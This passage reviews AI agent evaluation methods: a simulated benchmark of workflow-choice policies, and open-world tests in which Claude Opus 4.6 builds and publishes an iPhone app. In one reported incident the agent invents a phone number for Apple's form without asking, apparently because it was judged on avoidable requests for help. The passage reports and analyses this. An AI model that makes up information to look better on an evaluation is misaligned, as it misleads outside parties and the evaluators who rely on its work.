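*MetaRoute-Bench* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) isolates workflow choice completely, but in a simulation. It compares eight policies for deciding whether an agent should break a task down, use a tool, run code, delegate, check its work or answer immediately. Every policy uses the same simulated executor, so execution skill can't explain any difference between their results.

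The 180 tasks are numerical profiles, not written requests, and each lists the task's difficulty, its ambiguity and how much it needs each operation. Over 43,200 simulated runs, an adaptive policy that chose up to three operations based on these needs succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a fixed rule for each kind of work and 52.9% for answering immediately. The adaptive policy beat the fixed rule by 2.7 percentage points (95% interval about 0.8 to 4.7), but it cost 4.7% more, took 6.4% longer and had a slightly higher cost per successful task.

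No language model took part in these runs. The simulator calculates a task's chance of success and then draws the outcome at random. Before any operation helps, the chance is

0.69 − 0.075(*d* − 1) − 0.13*a*,

where *d* is the difficulty from 1 to 4 and *a* is the ambiguity. The average difficulty is 2.5 and the average ambiguity is about 0.39, which gives 0.527. That is almost exactly the score for answering at once, so this result follows directly from the formula. The formula also adds a benefit for each operation in proportion to the task's need for it, and the adaptive policy reads those same needs before it chooses. It would be surprising if the policy hadn't done well.

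Vidra and colleagues acknowledge all this and present the work as a method, not as evidence about real systems. More simulated runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the assumptions more realistic. The simulation is useful for checking an analysis before paying for real runs, because the tester knows the true answer. For example, a tester could build in a known loss from choice and see whether the planned number of tasks is enough to detect it. The strong result for the fixed rule also suggests using a simple rule, one an engineer could write in an afternoon, as the baseline that a model's own choices have to beat in real tests.

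### Open-world evaluations

At the opposite extreme, some researchers give an agent one long real-world task and study closely what it does. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach as a complement to benchmarks. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, and the researchers record each intervention.

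In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it on the App Store. It built a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple's decision came ten days later, and the app is now in the store. The agent needed human help five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once because it had lost track of login details it already had.

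The log showed two decisions that the result alone would not have revealed. The agent failed to request information when it made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login. It also made a good workflow decision that no benchmark designer had prepared. It noticed that it was spending heavily on checking whether Apple had replied and, without any prompting, handed the checks to other agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

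The test can't show how often the model would do either. The researchers had also told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. They accept that such evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of one model may differ more than two models do. They recommend publishing the logs and costs, doing practice runs first and stating exactly what ability the test measures.

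Someone reading a log closely can often tell that a decision was poor, but can't establish without a comparison run that a different decision would have changed the outcome. Apple, for instance, approved the app despite the invented phone number. On a private computer, a tester could save the state just before such a decision, then restart from there several times with each option prescribed and several times with the model choosing. This would take much less time than repeating a whole ten-day task, but it isn't possible when the decision affects an outside party such as Apple.

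Another experiment could build on the two AI research tests by Kirgis and colleagues, which reused the questions of unpublished papers. The original researchers already know an approach that led to a paper. They could give a second agent their plan, without the findings, and see whether it writes a better paper than the agent that chose its own approach. The plan would inevitably convey some of what they had learned. A better paper would therefore show that the second agent could do the work with expert direction, but not that poor judgment alone had limited the first agent.
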